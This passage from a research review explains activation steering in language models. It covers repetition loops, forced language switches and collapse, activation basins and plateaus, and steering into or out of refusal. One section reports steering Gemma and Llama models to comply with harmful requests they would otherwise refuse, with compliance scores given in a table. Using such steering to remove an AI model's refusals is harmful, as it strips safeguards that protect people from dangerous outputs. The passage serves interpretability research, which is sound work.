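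Penalties strong enough to prevent loops can damage good text. In the same study, a small frequency penalty left few persistent loops, but Llama's answers to list questions covered only 43% of the requested items on average, compared with 66% under the default settings. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.30 to a Gemma 4 model writing Rust code. The code needed the command "writeln!" many times, and the model replaced it with "writable!", which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 didn't affect the code.

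### Steering against repetition

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent loops by subtracting a direction for degeneration in activation space. They used difference-of-means vectors that pointed from degenerate passages to Conrad's own prose, but steering with them caused more degeneration. Starting from degenerate passages, the unsteered model wrote clean continuations 83% of the time. The share fell to 78% with a relative push of 0.05 away from degeneration and to 10% with a push of 0.5.

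The activation classifier, however, scored strong steering in the middle layers as successful. The vector had moved the activations into the range that the classifier labeled as clean text, but the generated text was broken. Evidently, later layers can still handle an activation badly even if it has the right value along one direction.

Similar repetition appears in continuous diffusion language models, which work very differently. Instead of writing from left to right, they start with random numbers for the whole text, refine them over many steps, and turn them into words only at the end. Many such models feed each step's guess at the finished text into the next step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, traced the build-up of repetition to this feedback. When they switched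 it off, the share of repeated four-word runs dropped from 7.22% to 0.09%, but a grammar score also fell from 80 to 52, so the model needs the feedback to write well.

They then estimated a repetition direction from the difference between very repetitive and less repetitive texts, and subtracted it at every step. The table below shows the results for one model. The third column measures how much the generated texts resemble each other, and the last column measures how closely they match a collection of web text.

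| Strength | Repeated four-word runs | Similarity among texts | Match with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.22% | 29 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 4.52% | 30 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.85% | 36 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.58% | 44 | 1 |

A steering strength of 0.5 removed more than a third of the repetition with few side effects. At a strength of 4, each text was less repetitive than some human news articles, but the texts had become much more like each other. Zhang and colleagues also report that repetition returns when the steering is too strong. In this sweep, repetition was still falling at a strength of 4, so the rebound presumably starts at higher strengths.

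They also subtracted a random direction at a strength of 0.5, and repetition rose to 8.62%. The increase is small and comes from a single random direction, but it fits Hiraoka and Inui's finding that arbitrary disturbances can also cause loops.

### A repetition mechanism or a general fallback?

One reading of this evidence is that some steering vectors happen to activate components that copy earlier tokens, and this starts the loop. Another is that a model loops whenever something disturbs its processing enough, because it can still match earlier tokens when it can no longer predict the next token.

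The first view explains why direction matters so much. Qwen loops when steered towards security but not towards self-direction, which would be odd if any disturbance could cause looping. Yao and colleagues also activated many ordinary features at once with almost no extra repetition, although they had chosen features that were individually harmless. Turner and colleagues found that random vectors did little harm, though they added them only at the front of the prompt.

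Loops in unsteered models favour the second view. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small, unsteered Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The model had apparently run out of constellations it could recall, but the numbered list was still incomplete.

Lazaridis and colleagues also found that editing a few neurons could prevent many of these loops. Across four Gemma 4 models, edits reduced loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 out of 384 answers. In one model, changing three of 430,080 neurons was enough, and random edits of the same size didn't work as well. The neurons that seemed most responsible for a loop varied from case to case, which makes a dedicated mechanism less likely than the three-neuron edit alone would suggest. Between different loops on the same prompt, the top 100 neurons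 overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20% in another. In many of the remaining failures in longer answers from the two larger models, the model instead spent thousands of tokens reconsidering a fact it couldn't recall.

The two views are compatible if disturbance usually triggers the loops and copying components produce them. Steering would weaken the model's prediction of what comes next, copying would take over, and the copied text would make more copying likely. A vector's direction would matter because some directions disturb the later layers more than others, and a few also act on the copying components. This explanation fits the results with random neurons, the failed attempts to steer away from degeneration and the low overlap between loops. It also fits the modest benefit of switching off repetition neurons, since a model has many ways to copy.

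A direct test would be to steer Llama 3.1 8B until it loops and then disable its induction heads and repetition neurons. If those components cause the damage, the text should become fluent again. If copying is only a fallback, the model should produce some other kind of nonsense instead of loops. The closest existing result is from Louapre, who made the text more fluent by penalising repeated tokens, but a penalty only changes the final scores and leaves the copying components running.

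## Steering between languages: when control becomes collapse

It is still unclear whether loops need a push in a particular direction or just any large disturbance. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this directly for changes of language by steering seven models from one language into another and comparing the results with random pushes of the same length.

Language is easier to score than most steering targets because software can count Chinese characters without a judge. Srivastav generated about 1.32 million replies from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and IBM Granite models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The tests varied the layer, the strength, the prompt format and the language pair (English–Chinese, English–Spanish or Chinese–Spanish). Replies were at most 40 tokens long and were generated by always taking the most likely next token, with no repetition penalty.

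### Finding the language direction

Srivastav took 10,000 or 20,000 translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the 150 directions along which these activations varied most. Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages, measured by the gap between their averages relative to their spread. The steering formula is:

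h ← h + αΔd

Here d is the language direction, a unit vector, and Δ is the average distance between English and Chinese activations along it. A strength of 1 therefore moves an average English activation to the Chinese average along d, and a strength of 5 overshoots that average by 4Δ. Srivastav tested strengths of up to 30, usually steering the last token of the prompt and every generated token.

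A CAA vector for language also points from one language's average to the other's, but it includes every difference between the two averages, not just the one along d. Srivastav compared the two methods on Qwen 3.5-2B at the same relative push. The language direction produced Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for CAA. When steering the opposite way, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%.

### Random pushes of the same length

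The main control experiment used layer 18 of 24 in Qwen 3.5-2B. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in the replies.

| Prompt | Unsteered | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, steered towards Chinese | Almost none | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese, steered towards English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

A random push of the same length as the push along the language direction left the model's output language almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that any large enough disturbance makes a model switch languages.

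Geometry helps explain the result. This model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. A random push at a strength of 5 therefore moves the activation along the language direction by only about 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 of the distance between English and Chinese.

The contrast was less clear in some other models. Random pushes moved some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English when the prompt was Chinese, although the language direction still had a stronger effect. So a general disturbance might make a Chinese conversation lapse into English, but it is a poor explanation for Chinese characters appearing in an English conversation.

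### Late layers and collapse

Srivastav looked for collapse in 20 sweeps, each covering every layer of one model in one steering direction. That total matches six directions for each of the two smallest models and two for each of four larger ones, so the two smallest probably account for more than half of the sweeps.

All 20 sweeps showed some form of collapse in the late layers when the steering was strong enough. The median onset was three quarters of the way through the network, or layer 24 of a 32-layer model. Repetition rose sharply from there, and token entropy fell in 19 of the 20 sweeps. The final layer was clearly worse than the rest in only 12 sweeps, so collapse isn't confined to that layer.

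Every model broke at some strength, which is unsurprising because the strongest settings moved activations far beyond the target language's average. The location of the damage is more informative. In the reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier, vectors from layers near the output also concentrated probability on a few tokens, which would lower entropy and encourage repetition.

But the pushes may also have been larger in late layers. The strength α multiplies the distance between the languages, and that distance can change with depth. In Granite, strong steering produced a much larger relative push in later layers than in earlier ones. The sweeps compare layers at the same α, so we can't tell from them how much of the late collapse comes from the layer rather than the size of the push.

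Collapse also took different forms within a single model. Strong late steering towards English made Qwen 3.5-2B repeat itself with very concentrated token probabilities (low entropy). Steering towards Chinese also caused repetition, but without the same drop in entropy. Because the software always picked the most likely token, a token needed only a small lead in probability to keep a loop going. Random sampling might have broken some of these loops.

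Steering sometimes works best in late layers, so avoiding them is not a general solution. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23. Steering from English to Spanish worked well in two ranges, layers 5 to 7 and layers 17 to 21.

Other studies report conflicting results for late layers. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse-autoencoder features specific to one language, and found that later layers generally worked best. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used difference-of-means vectors on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. At the latest of the four layers they tested, the combined score for language and relevance was close to zero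 in every model and at every strength.

A score near zero can mean either that the text collapsed or that the model wrote a good answer in the wrong language, because the harmonic mean Kang and colleagues used is zero in both cases. They tried the same strengths at every layer, up to 8 for the Llama models. Louapre's rule is that activation length roughly equals the layer number, so a strength of 8 is about half the activation length at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B but only a quarter at layer 32. Their steering may therefore have been too weak in later layers. Zwirner and colleagues instead set each feature's strength by how much more active it was in the target language, and this difference was larger in later layers.

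### The right language without an answer

A reply can be entirely in Chinese and still be useless. Srivastav tested this by steering Qwen 3.5-2B towards Chinese on 200 English questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. A reply counted as valid if it ended with a choice in the required format.

| Condition | Replies with Chinese reasoning | Valid answers | Correct answers |
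|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Told to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering was the best method judged by language alone, but it produced no valid answers, so the test can't show whether the model could still work out the science.

With moderate steering, most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. The model gave 174 valid answers, and 161 of them (92.5%) were correct. That rate is about the same as without steering, though the questions it didn't validly answer may have been harder than average. When told to use Chinese, the model gave 198 valid answers, and 171 of them (86%) were correct. The difference in overall accuracy between the instruction and moderate steering could be due to chance.

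Steering a model into another language can also change the content of its replies. Srivastav had a language model compare 800 steered replies with the unsteered ones, without telling it which was which. For Qwen 3.5-2B steered from Chinese to English, it examined 18 replies that were in English and not repetitive. It judged that 13 kept the facts of the original reply and 2 contradicted it.

In one example, given a Chinese news sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, the unsteered model confirmed in Chinese that Dylan had won the 2016 prize for literature. With steering at layer 18 and a strength of 2, it replied in fluent English that "Bob Dylan was never awarded the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature". Only 0.3% of the characters in the model's replies at this setting were Chinese, so the setting would score as nearly perfect on a character count.

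Steering along a language direction can lower or raise the accuracy of a model's answers, depending on the method. According to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), an earlier steering method for keeping models in the user's language lowered question-answering accuracy by 4 percentage points for a Gemma model and almost 12 for a Llama model. The paper's own steering method raised accuracy for Gemma and Qwen.

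*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used the unsteered model to score replies produced with language vectors, at strengths chosen for each language. The model assigned them nearly as high a probability as its own replies, and accuracy on the tasks rose by 4.86 points on average. A model can also assign high probability to repetitive loops, but loops wouldn't have improved accuracy. So well-chosen language steering can keep the text within what the model would normally write.

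### Replies in two languages

At some settings, the model mixes the two languages. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from Spanish to English at layers 12 and 14, replies began "La statement you provided contains". When steered from Chinese to English at layer 12, the model wrote a full sentence in Chinese, began the next with Dylan's name in Chinese characters and continued in English.

One pair of samples from Llama 3.2 1B suggests that mixing languages can be an intermediate stage between replying in Spanish and replying in English. At layer 9 and a steering strength of 1, the model answered a Spanish prompt with "¿Podrías proporcionar más contexto o clarify qué te refieres?", a Spanish question with the English verb "clarify". At a strength of 2, it replied entirely in English.

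In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) used steering to stop a model from mixing languages. They translated the second half of each of a set of TED talk openings into another language, then had Llama 3.2 1B continue the text while they steered it back to English in its last two layers. An index of language mixing was between 0.59 and 0.81 without steering and between 0.01 and 0.23 with it, depending on the language and the setting. It was 0.02 for continuations of texts entirely in English.

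Two published samples illustrate how fragile the method is. In the first, the prompt ended in Spanish, and the steered model continued with "de that I had the opportunity to work with the first two editions", which is English apart from its first word. In the second, the prompt ended in Russian, and the model wrote "first year of the first year of the first year". The steering removed the Russian but produced a loop. The loop would get a perfect score on a measure of language mixing because every word is English.

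The formula they used makes large overshoots likely. If p is an activation's component along the language direction, measured from the average, steering changes it to:

p′ = (1 + s)p

Setting s to −1 removes the component. For Llama, Goncharov and colleagues chose values between −3.5 and −5, which reverse the component and make it 2.5 to 4 times as large. They report that small changes in s could turn fluent mixed text into repetition.

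The researchers' way of finding the direction may have added to the problem. They used the direction along which activations varied most, which needn't be the one that best separates the languages. For English and Hindi in a small Qwen model, the best value of s was +5, whereas it was negative in every other case. They took this as a sign that the direction mainly represented something other than language.

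Zwirner and colleagues saw a different problem, in which models kept writing after they finished a translation. The researchers asked the models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and used their features to set it. On average, 92% of outputs were in the intended language, and the translations were mostly correct. But one French and one Spanish translation each ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2". After a Chinese translation, the model repeated the English source sentence, switching to Chinese characters partway through, and then gave the same translation again.

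Making the steering 50% stronger did not lower translation quality, so a strength just above a safe limit doesn't fully explain these runaway endings. Steering may have made the models less likely to produce their end marker, but the team didn't measure this.

### The pull towards English

Steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. The table shows the share of replies in each sweep that scored at least 0.8 for the target language and less than 0.5 for repetition.

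| Model | Other language | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |

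The scoring probably exaggerates the difference for Chinese. Srivastav measured the share of Chinese characters and reversed the scale when steering towards English, so any text without Chinese characters would count as English, including nonsense. To count as Chinese, a reply had to be at least 80% Chinese characters, but Qwen 3.5-2B's unsteered Chinese replies averaged only 89%, perhaps because of foreign names, digits and punctuation. For English and Spanish, however, Srivastav used a language classifier, and steering towards English still worked more widely than towards Spanish.

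Steering between Chinese and Spanish was not consistently easier in either direction. A general pull towards the Latin alphabet should have made steering from Chinese to Spanish easier, so the pull seems specific to English. This is probably because these models were trained on more English text than text in any other language. In the tests reported in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Gemma often answered in English even without steering, whatever the language of the prompt.

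Srivastav also tested removing the language component. When Qwen 3.5-2B was answering Chinese prompts, removing the component in early or middle layers made little difference, presumably because later layers could recover the language from the rest of the activation. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the replies were mostly in English.

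Removing the component moves every activation to the average of the English and Chinese sentences, halfway between the two languages. Chinese activations moved there tend to produce English, but this doesn't show that English is what remains when a model has no information about which language to use.

One of Srivastav's samples complicates even this reading. Steering an English prompt at layer 24 with a strength of 0.5 should also move an average activation about halfway, but the model answered in Chinese. A single sample is weak evidence, and activations during a reply may differ from those at the ends of UN sentences, but the result suggests that position along one direction doesn't fully determine the language. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which each language has its own region of activations, called a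 basin, and later layers pull the points within it closer together.

### Language drift as a side effect

In the experiments so far, the researchers meant to change the language. Language drift can also be a side effect of steering towards something else, but few studies have measured how often this happens.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, steered Gemma 2 9B towards formal or informal language, using features that activate on slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages at six strengths, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). About 10% of the roughly 1,080 completions were in the wrong language, usually English. This drift was below 5% for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and below 20% for each of the others.

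The slang features themselves are a more likely cause of this pattern than the strength of the steering. The strongest formal setting was one and a half times as strong as the strongest informal one, yet the model kept to the right language most reliably when steered towards formality. Steering towards slang partly steered the model towards English. When Kialy and colleagues applied the features' directions directly to the token scores, about half of them favoured informal expressions such as "dudes" and "vibes". Even a feature that distinguished slang in Hebrew and Russian, but not in English, favoured English words such as "crazy" and "gonna".

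When steering is strong, even a small overlap between the steering vector and a language direction can be enough to change the output language. If a slang vector of length 1 has a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction for English, adding it at a strength of 100 also moves the activation 100 × 0.1 = 10 units along the English direction.

The 10% figure is a rough estimate of the side effect because it includes completions at a steering strength of zero. Kialy and colleagues don't give a separate rate for those, so some of the drift may have happened without steering. They tested how random features affect formality, but not how they affect language.

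Steering with features that carry little information about language should cause less drift, though this is a conjecture. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to select such features from those active when Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B solved problems correctly in English or Spanish. They discarded the most common candidates, which often reflected general writing habits rather than reasoning, and added most of the others while the models worked in Korean, Thai, Swahili or Vietnamese.

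Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, test and languages. But a correct number or answer option counts whatever language the model reasons in, so these scores can't show whether the models drifted into English or Spanish.

There is even less evidence about drift in the other direction, from English into another language or script. Kialy and colleagues also checked their English completions, but they give no separate figure for them and report only isolated switches into other languages. The evidence that ordinary steering makes a model insert Chinese or Thai into an English reply is anecdotal, and such characters can have other causes.

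In August and September 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces these characters to a configuration error on some of the company's servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

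In Anthropic's example, a Thai greeting appears in an English reply. Srivastav's steering often changed the language of the whole reply because it pushed every new token in the same direction. An isolated foreign word is therefore weak evidence that a model's activations have moved towards another language. Anthropic reversed the configuration change and now tests for unexpected characters before releasing updates.

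## Stable regions of activation space and what happens between them

Steering often does little up to a certain strength and then changes the output abruptly. The loss of fluency that Louapre observed and some of the language switches that Srivastav observed both happened over a narrow range of strengths. One explanation is that activation space consists of regions with fairly sharp borders. Steering within a region would hardly affect the output, but near a border a small increase in strength would change it a lot.

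*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, describes the shape of these regions and tests whether steering moves activations between them. It builds on simpler experiments that began with GPT-2.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Interim research report*, took activations from an early layer of the smallest GPT-2 and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. Heimersheim calls the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

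Turning an activation by 40 degrees with a vector at right angles to it takes a relative push of 0.84, so GPT-2 could absorb a large disturbance. But Heimersheim disturbed only one token at one layer, and warned that GPT-2 might simply be "weird if you go off distribution".

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. One test on a small Qwen model started from "The house at the end of the street was very" and moved toward the same prompt with "in" as the last word. The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which suggests that similar prompts share a region.

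Models with random weights showed no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training, so models learn these regions. The jumps were also sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues found the regions in several model families but not in Gemma, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

The plateaus build up gradually from layer to layer. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim held either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large constant while they moved an activation between two prompts. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely.

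A version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation evidently isn't needed for the flat stretch around an ordinary activation, though it does explain why the output levels off at very large steering strengths. But this version was originally trained with normalisation, and a model trained without it from the start might behave differently.

### Moving an activation around a circle

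Finlayson and colleagues start with an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, and move the activation around a circle:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u also has length 1. At 0 degrees the point is the original activation x, at 90 degrees it points along u, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way from x. Every point on the circle has the same length as x.

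They pass the circle through one or more layers and measure the gaps between neighbouring points afterwards. For an activation of length 15, points one degree apart on the circle start 0.26 apart. The layers might pull them together to a gap of 0.1 or spread them to a gap of 2. A basin is a stretch of the circle where the final gaps are smaller than on either side, and a barrier is the stretch of large gaps between two basins.

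The researchers used circles because straight lines had proved difficult. Far along a straight line, an activation becomes so long that the layers do little more than add a constant vector to it, the case Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed in their proof. A circle avoids this, but it also leaves out the extra length that ordinary steering adds.

Some experiments also removed all earlier text except the marker at the start of the input. This isolates the feed-forward parts, but real steering happens in context, where attention can bring in information from other tokens.

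### Telling natural activations from synthetic ones

If basins reflect what a model has learned from text, they should look different around synthetic activations than around natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with several kinds of synthetic ones. Samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations were the hardest to distinguish from them.

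One difference was that natural activations usually got somewhat longer as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones often got shorter. Shrinking is unusual, because adding an unrelated vector in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always makes an activation longer. If an activation of length 15 gains a vector of length 5 at right angles, its new length is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8. To shorten an activation, the vector a layer adds has to point partly in the opposite direction.

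The second difference was that a barrier usually separated two natural activations on the same circle, while two synthetic activations generally shared one basin. This contrast appeared only after several layers.

The table shows how well each difference separated natural activations from the Gaussian samples, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen Gaussian sample. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

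| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Change in length, worst layer reported | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Barrier between two activations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

The best layers separate the two kinds almost perfectly, but the worst do little or no better than guessing. The barrier test is more convincing because the researchers checked it on 128 new pairs in each model.

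The model can therefore process an activation differently from real ones even when its averages and correlations are realistic. Similarly, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. This may partly explain why Louapre gained so little by steering with eight features at once.

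Later layers seem to reduce the difference between synthetic and natural activations. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at various layers, their growth in length gradually approached that of natural ones. They interpret this as error correction, with the layers moving unusual activations towards natural regions. But growth in length is only an indirect sign of where an activation lies. Each later layer adds its own output to the activation, so the synthetic part would make up a smaller share even without correction.

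### One push into the refusal basin

Finlayson and colleagues steered towards refusal with a vector computed by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones, both taken at the token that ends the user's message. Adding this vector can make a chat model refuse harmless requests. Researchers usually add it at low strength to every token.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many activations had two basins along this direction. The model's activations lay in the compliance basin when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusal basin when it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?"

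The researchers then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin, pushing harder than usual. The model refused, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

The later tokens could attend to the first token's altered activation, and they also followed text that already contained the start of a refusal. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and neither does the one-token steering that Zhu and Zhu tested. It also shows individual examples, not a rate over many requests.

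More than one direction can produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacked an ability. The directions were clearly different, but steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, while other features affect their style. Several directions leading into one refusal basin would also fit this result.

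### Choosing the strength for each token

The language experiment gives firmer evidence because it covers thousands of tokens. Finlayson and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's layer-16 activations on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. On a sphere through sample activations, each language had its own basin. English had the largest, which fits Srivastav's finding that steering towards English works at more settings.

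If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed strength should often leave an activation short of the Chinese basin or push it too far. The researchers therefore chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point in the neighbouring basin where the layers spread points apart least. They did not steer an activation if its only other basin lay in the English direction, which usually meant the output was already Chinese.

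They compared this adaptive rule with the unscaled vector and with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia tokens. An "oracle" tried different strengths for each token and kept the best one, which gives an upper limit. The table shows the most likely next token for 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The rows don't add up to 100% because some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

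| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled vector | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The adaptive rule beat the tuned strength by a statistically significant margin on both sets. It avoided only 63 more non-Chinese tokens out of 10,000 on Wikipedia, about 9% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle, but 157 more on other web pages, or 37% of the gap. The larger gain on unfamiliar text is useful in practice because a fixed strength tuned on one kind of text may not suit another.

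The result supports the basin account, but the adaptive rule might do better only because it adjusts the strength to each activation, which the fixed strengths don't. A simpler rule could make that adjustment without using basins, for example by moving every activation to the Chinese average along the vector, as a clamp does. If this worked as well, the gain wouldn't depend on basins.

### How later layers might cancel a push

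Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a possible source of this resistance. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, versus almost zero for unrelated vectors. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

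The researchers then scaled one layer's output up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the correction depends on the size of the output. It also varies by direction, with a response close to −1 in some directions and about +0.5 in others. A response of −1 cancels a push completely, so a push of 4 would disappear, while a response of +0.5 would increase it to 6.

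The correction began to weaken when Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's output to more than twice its normal size. They suggest that feature steering can need values of up to ten times a feature's maximum because the next layer cancels weaker pushes. This would produce a threshold, but they amplified the layers' own outputs, not steering vectors.

This mechanism also cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it. In GPT-2, at least, something else in the feed-forward parts must cause the resistance.

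A theory of how models store concepts could explain this resistance. If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, the features can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others. The model would then need to suppress this noise while still responding to real features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this idea on six models. They turned activations towards a concept, such as gender or wealth, towards another concept, or towards a mixture of the two, and measured how far they had to go to leave the plateau. They fitted this formula:

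(a/A)ᵖ + (b/B)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions when the plateau ends, and A and B are the sizes each would need to end it alone. If p is 2, the model treats a mixture like any other direction. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push than a pure concept.

The median p in Gemma 2 9B was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. For concept directions, p was also above 2 in the other five models. The difference is consistent but small. When A and B are equal, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push, or only 5% larger when p is 2.3. The real difference may be greater, because concept vectors only approximate a model's own features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4.

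Sensitivity varied much more between individual directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. This is a more likely reason why the same steering strength can be too weak for some features and produce gibberish for others.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness that models learn in training, rather than error correction. The evidence that concept directions are special has also been revised before. In a later note on *Interim research report*, Heimersheim became less confident in an early finding that GPT-2 responds more to pushes towards real activations than to random pushes, because much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

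### Keeping steered activations in the usual range

If steering causes damage by pushing activations out of their usual range, it should do less harm when it keeps them inside. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025) collected activations on prompts where a model already showed the target behaviour and estimated the distribution of those activations. For each token and layer, their method applies the strongest push that keeps the activation within the distance that covers 95% of the collected examples.

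Suppose that, along one dimension, the target activations average 10 and nearly all lie below 14. An activation at 3 can increase by up to 11 without passing 14, but one at 12 can increase by only 2. A fixed push of 7 would move the first to 10 and the second to 19, far outside the range.

In one test, the researchers steered models to comply with harmful requests. They compared their method with steering at fixed strengths and with MERA, which raises each activation to a set value along the vector without checking whether the result is plausible. In the table, a score of 1 means steering turned every refusal into compliance, and a negative score means the model complied less often than it did without steering.

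| Method | Score, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity, Gemma 2 2B | Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.92 | 7.9 | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| MERA | 0.01 | 18.1 | −1.00 | 27.5 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.69 | 8.2 | 0.66 | 6.0 |

MERA scored low partly because the judge counted collapsed or repetitive answers as failures. One answer from Gemma began normally and then broke into fragments such as "amphe", "here" and "for the". MERA's average steering strength on this task was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues argue that the stronger steering drove activations out of their usual range.

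This is plausible, but a push can also do damage simply because it is large, and the researchers didn't compare equally strong pushes inside and outside the range. They also calibrated MERA on a different task, detecting spam messages. On Gemma, a fixed strength of 1 worked about as well as their method, with lower perplexity. The advantage of checking the range was clearer across all six models and three open-ended tasks, where a single fixed strength was often too weak.

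Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, because they repaired activations after steering. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. To repair a steered activation, they mixed it with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise. This moves the activation back towards the range the diffusion model learned while preserving much of the steered concept.

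They tested the repair on 500 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B at a range of strengths. It made the text more fluent at the same concept score, so it did more than weaken the steering. In an experiment on evil personas, steering at strength 3 with the repair was as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it. In a smaller Llama model, diffusion models trained with more computing power improved steering more.

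One of their samples links the usual range directly to loops. A model steered towards scientific testing methods kept repeating "the determination of the method for", but with the repair it wrote a normal sentence about following official testing methods. This is a single chosen example, and the main results measure general fluency, not how often the model looped.

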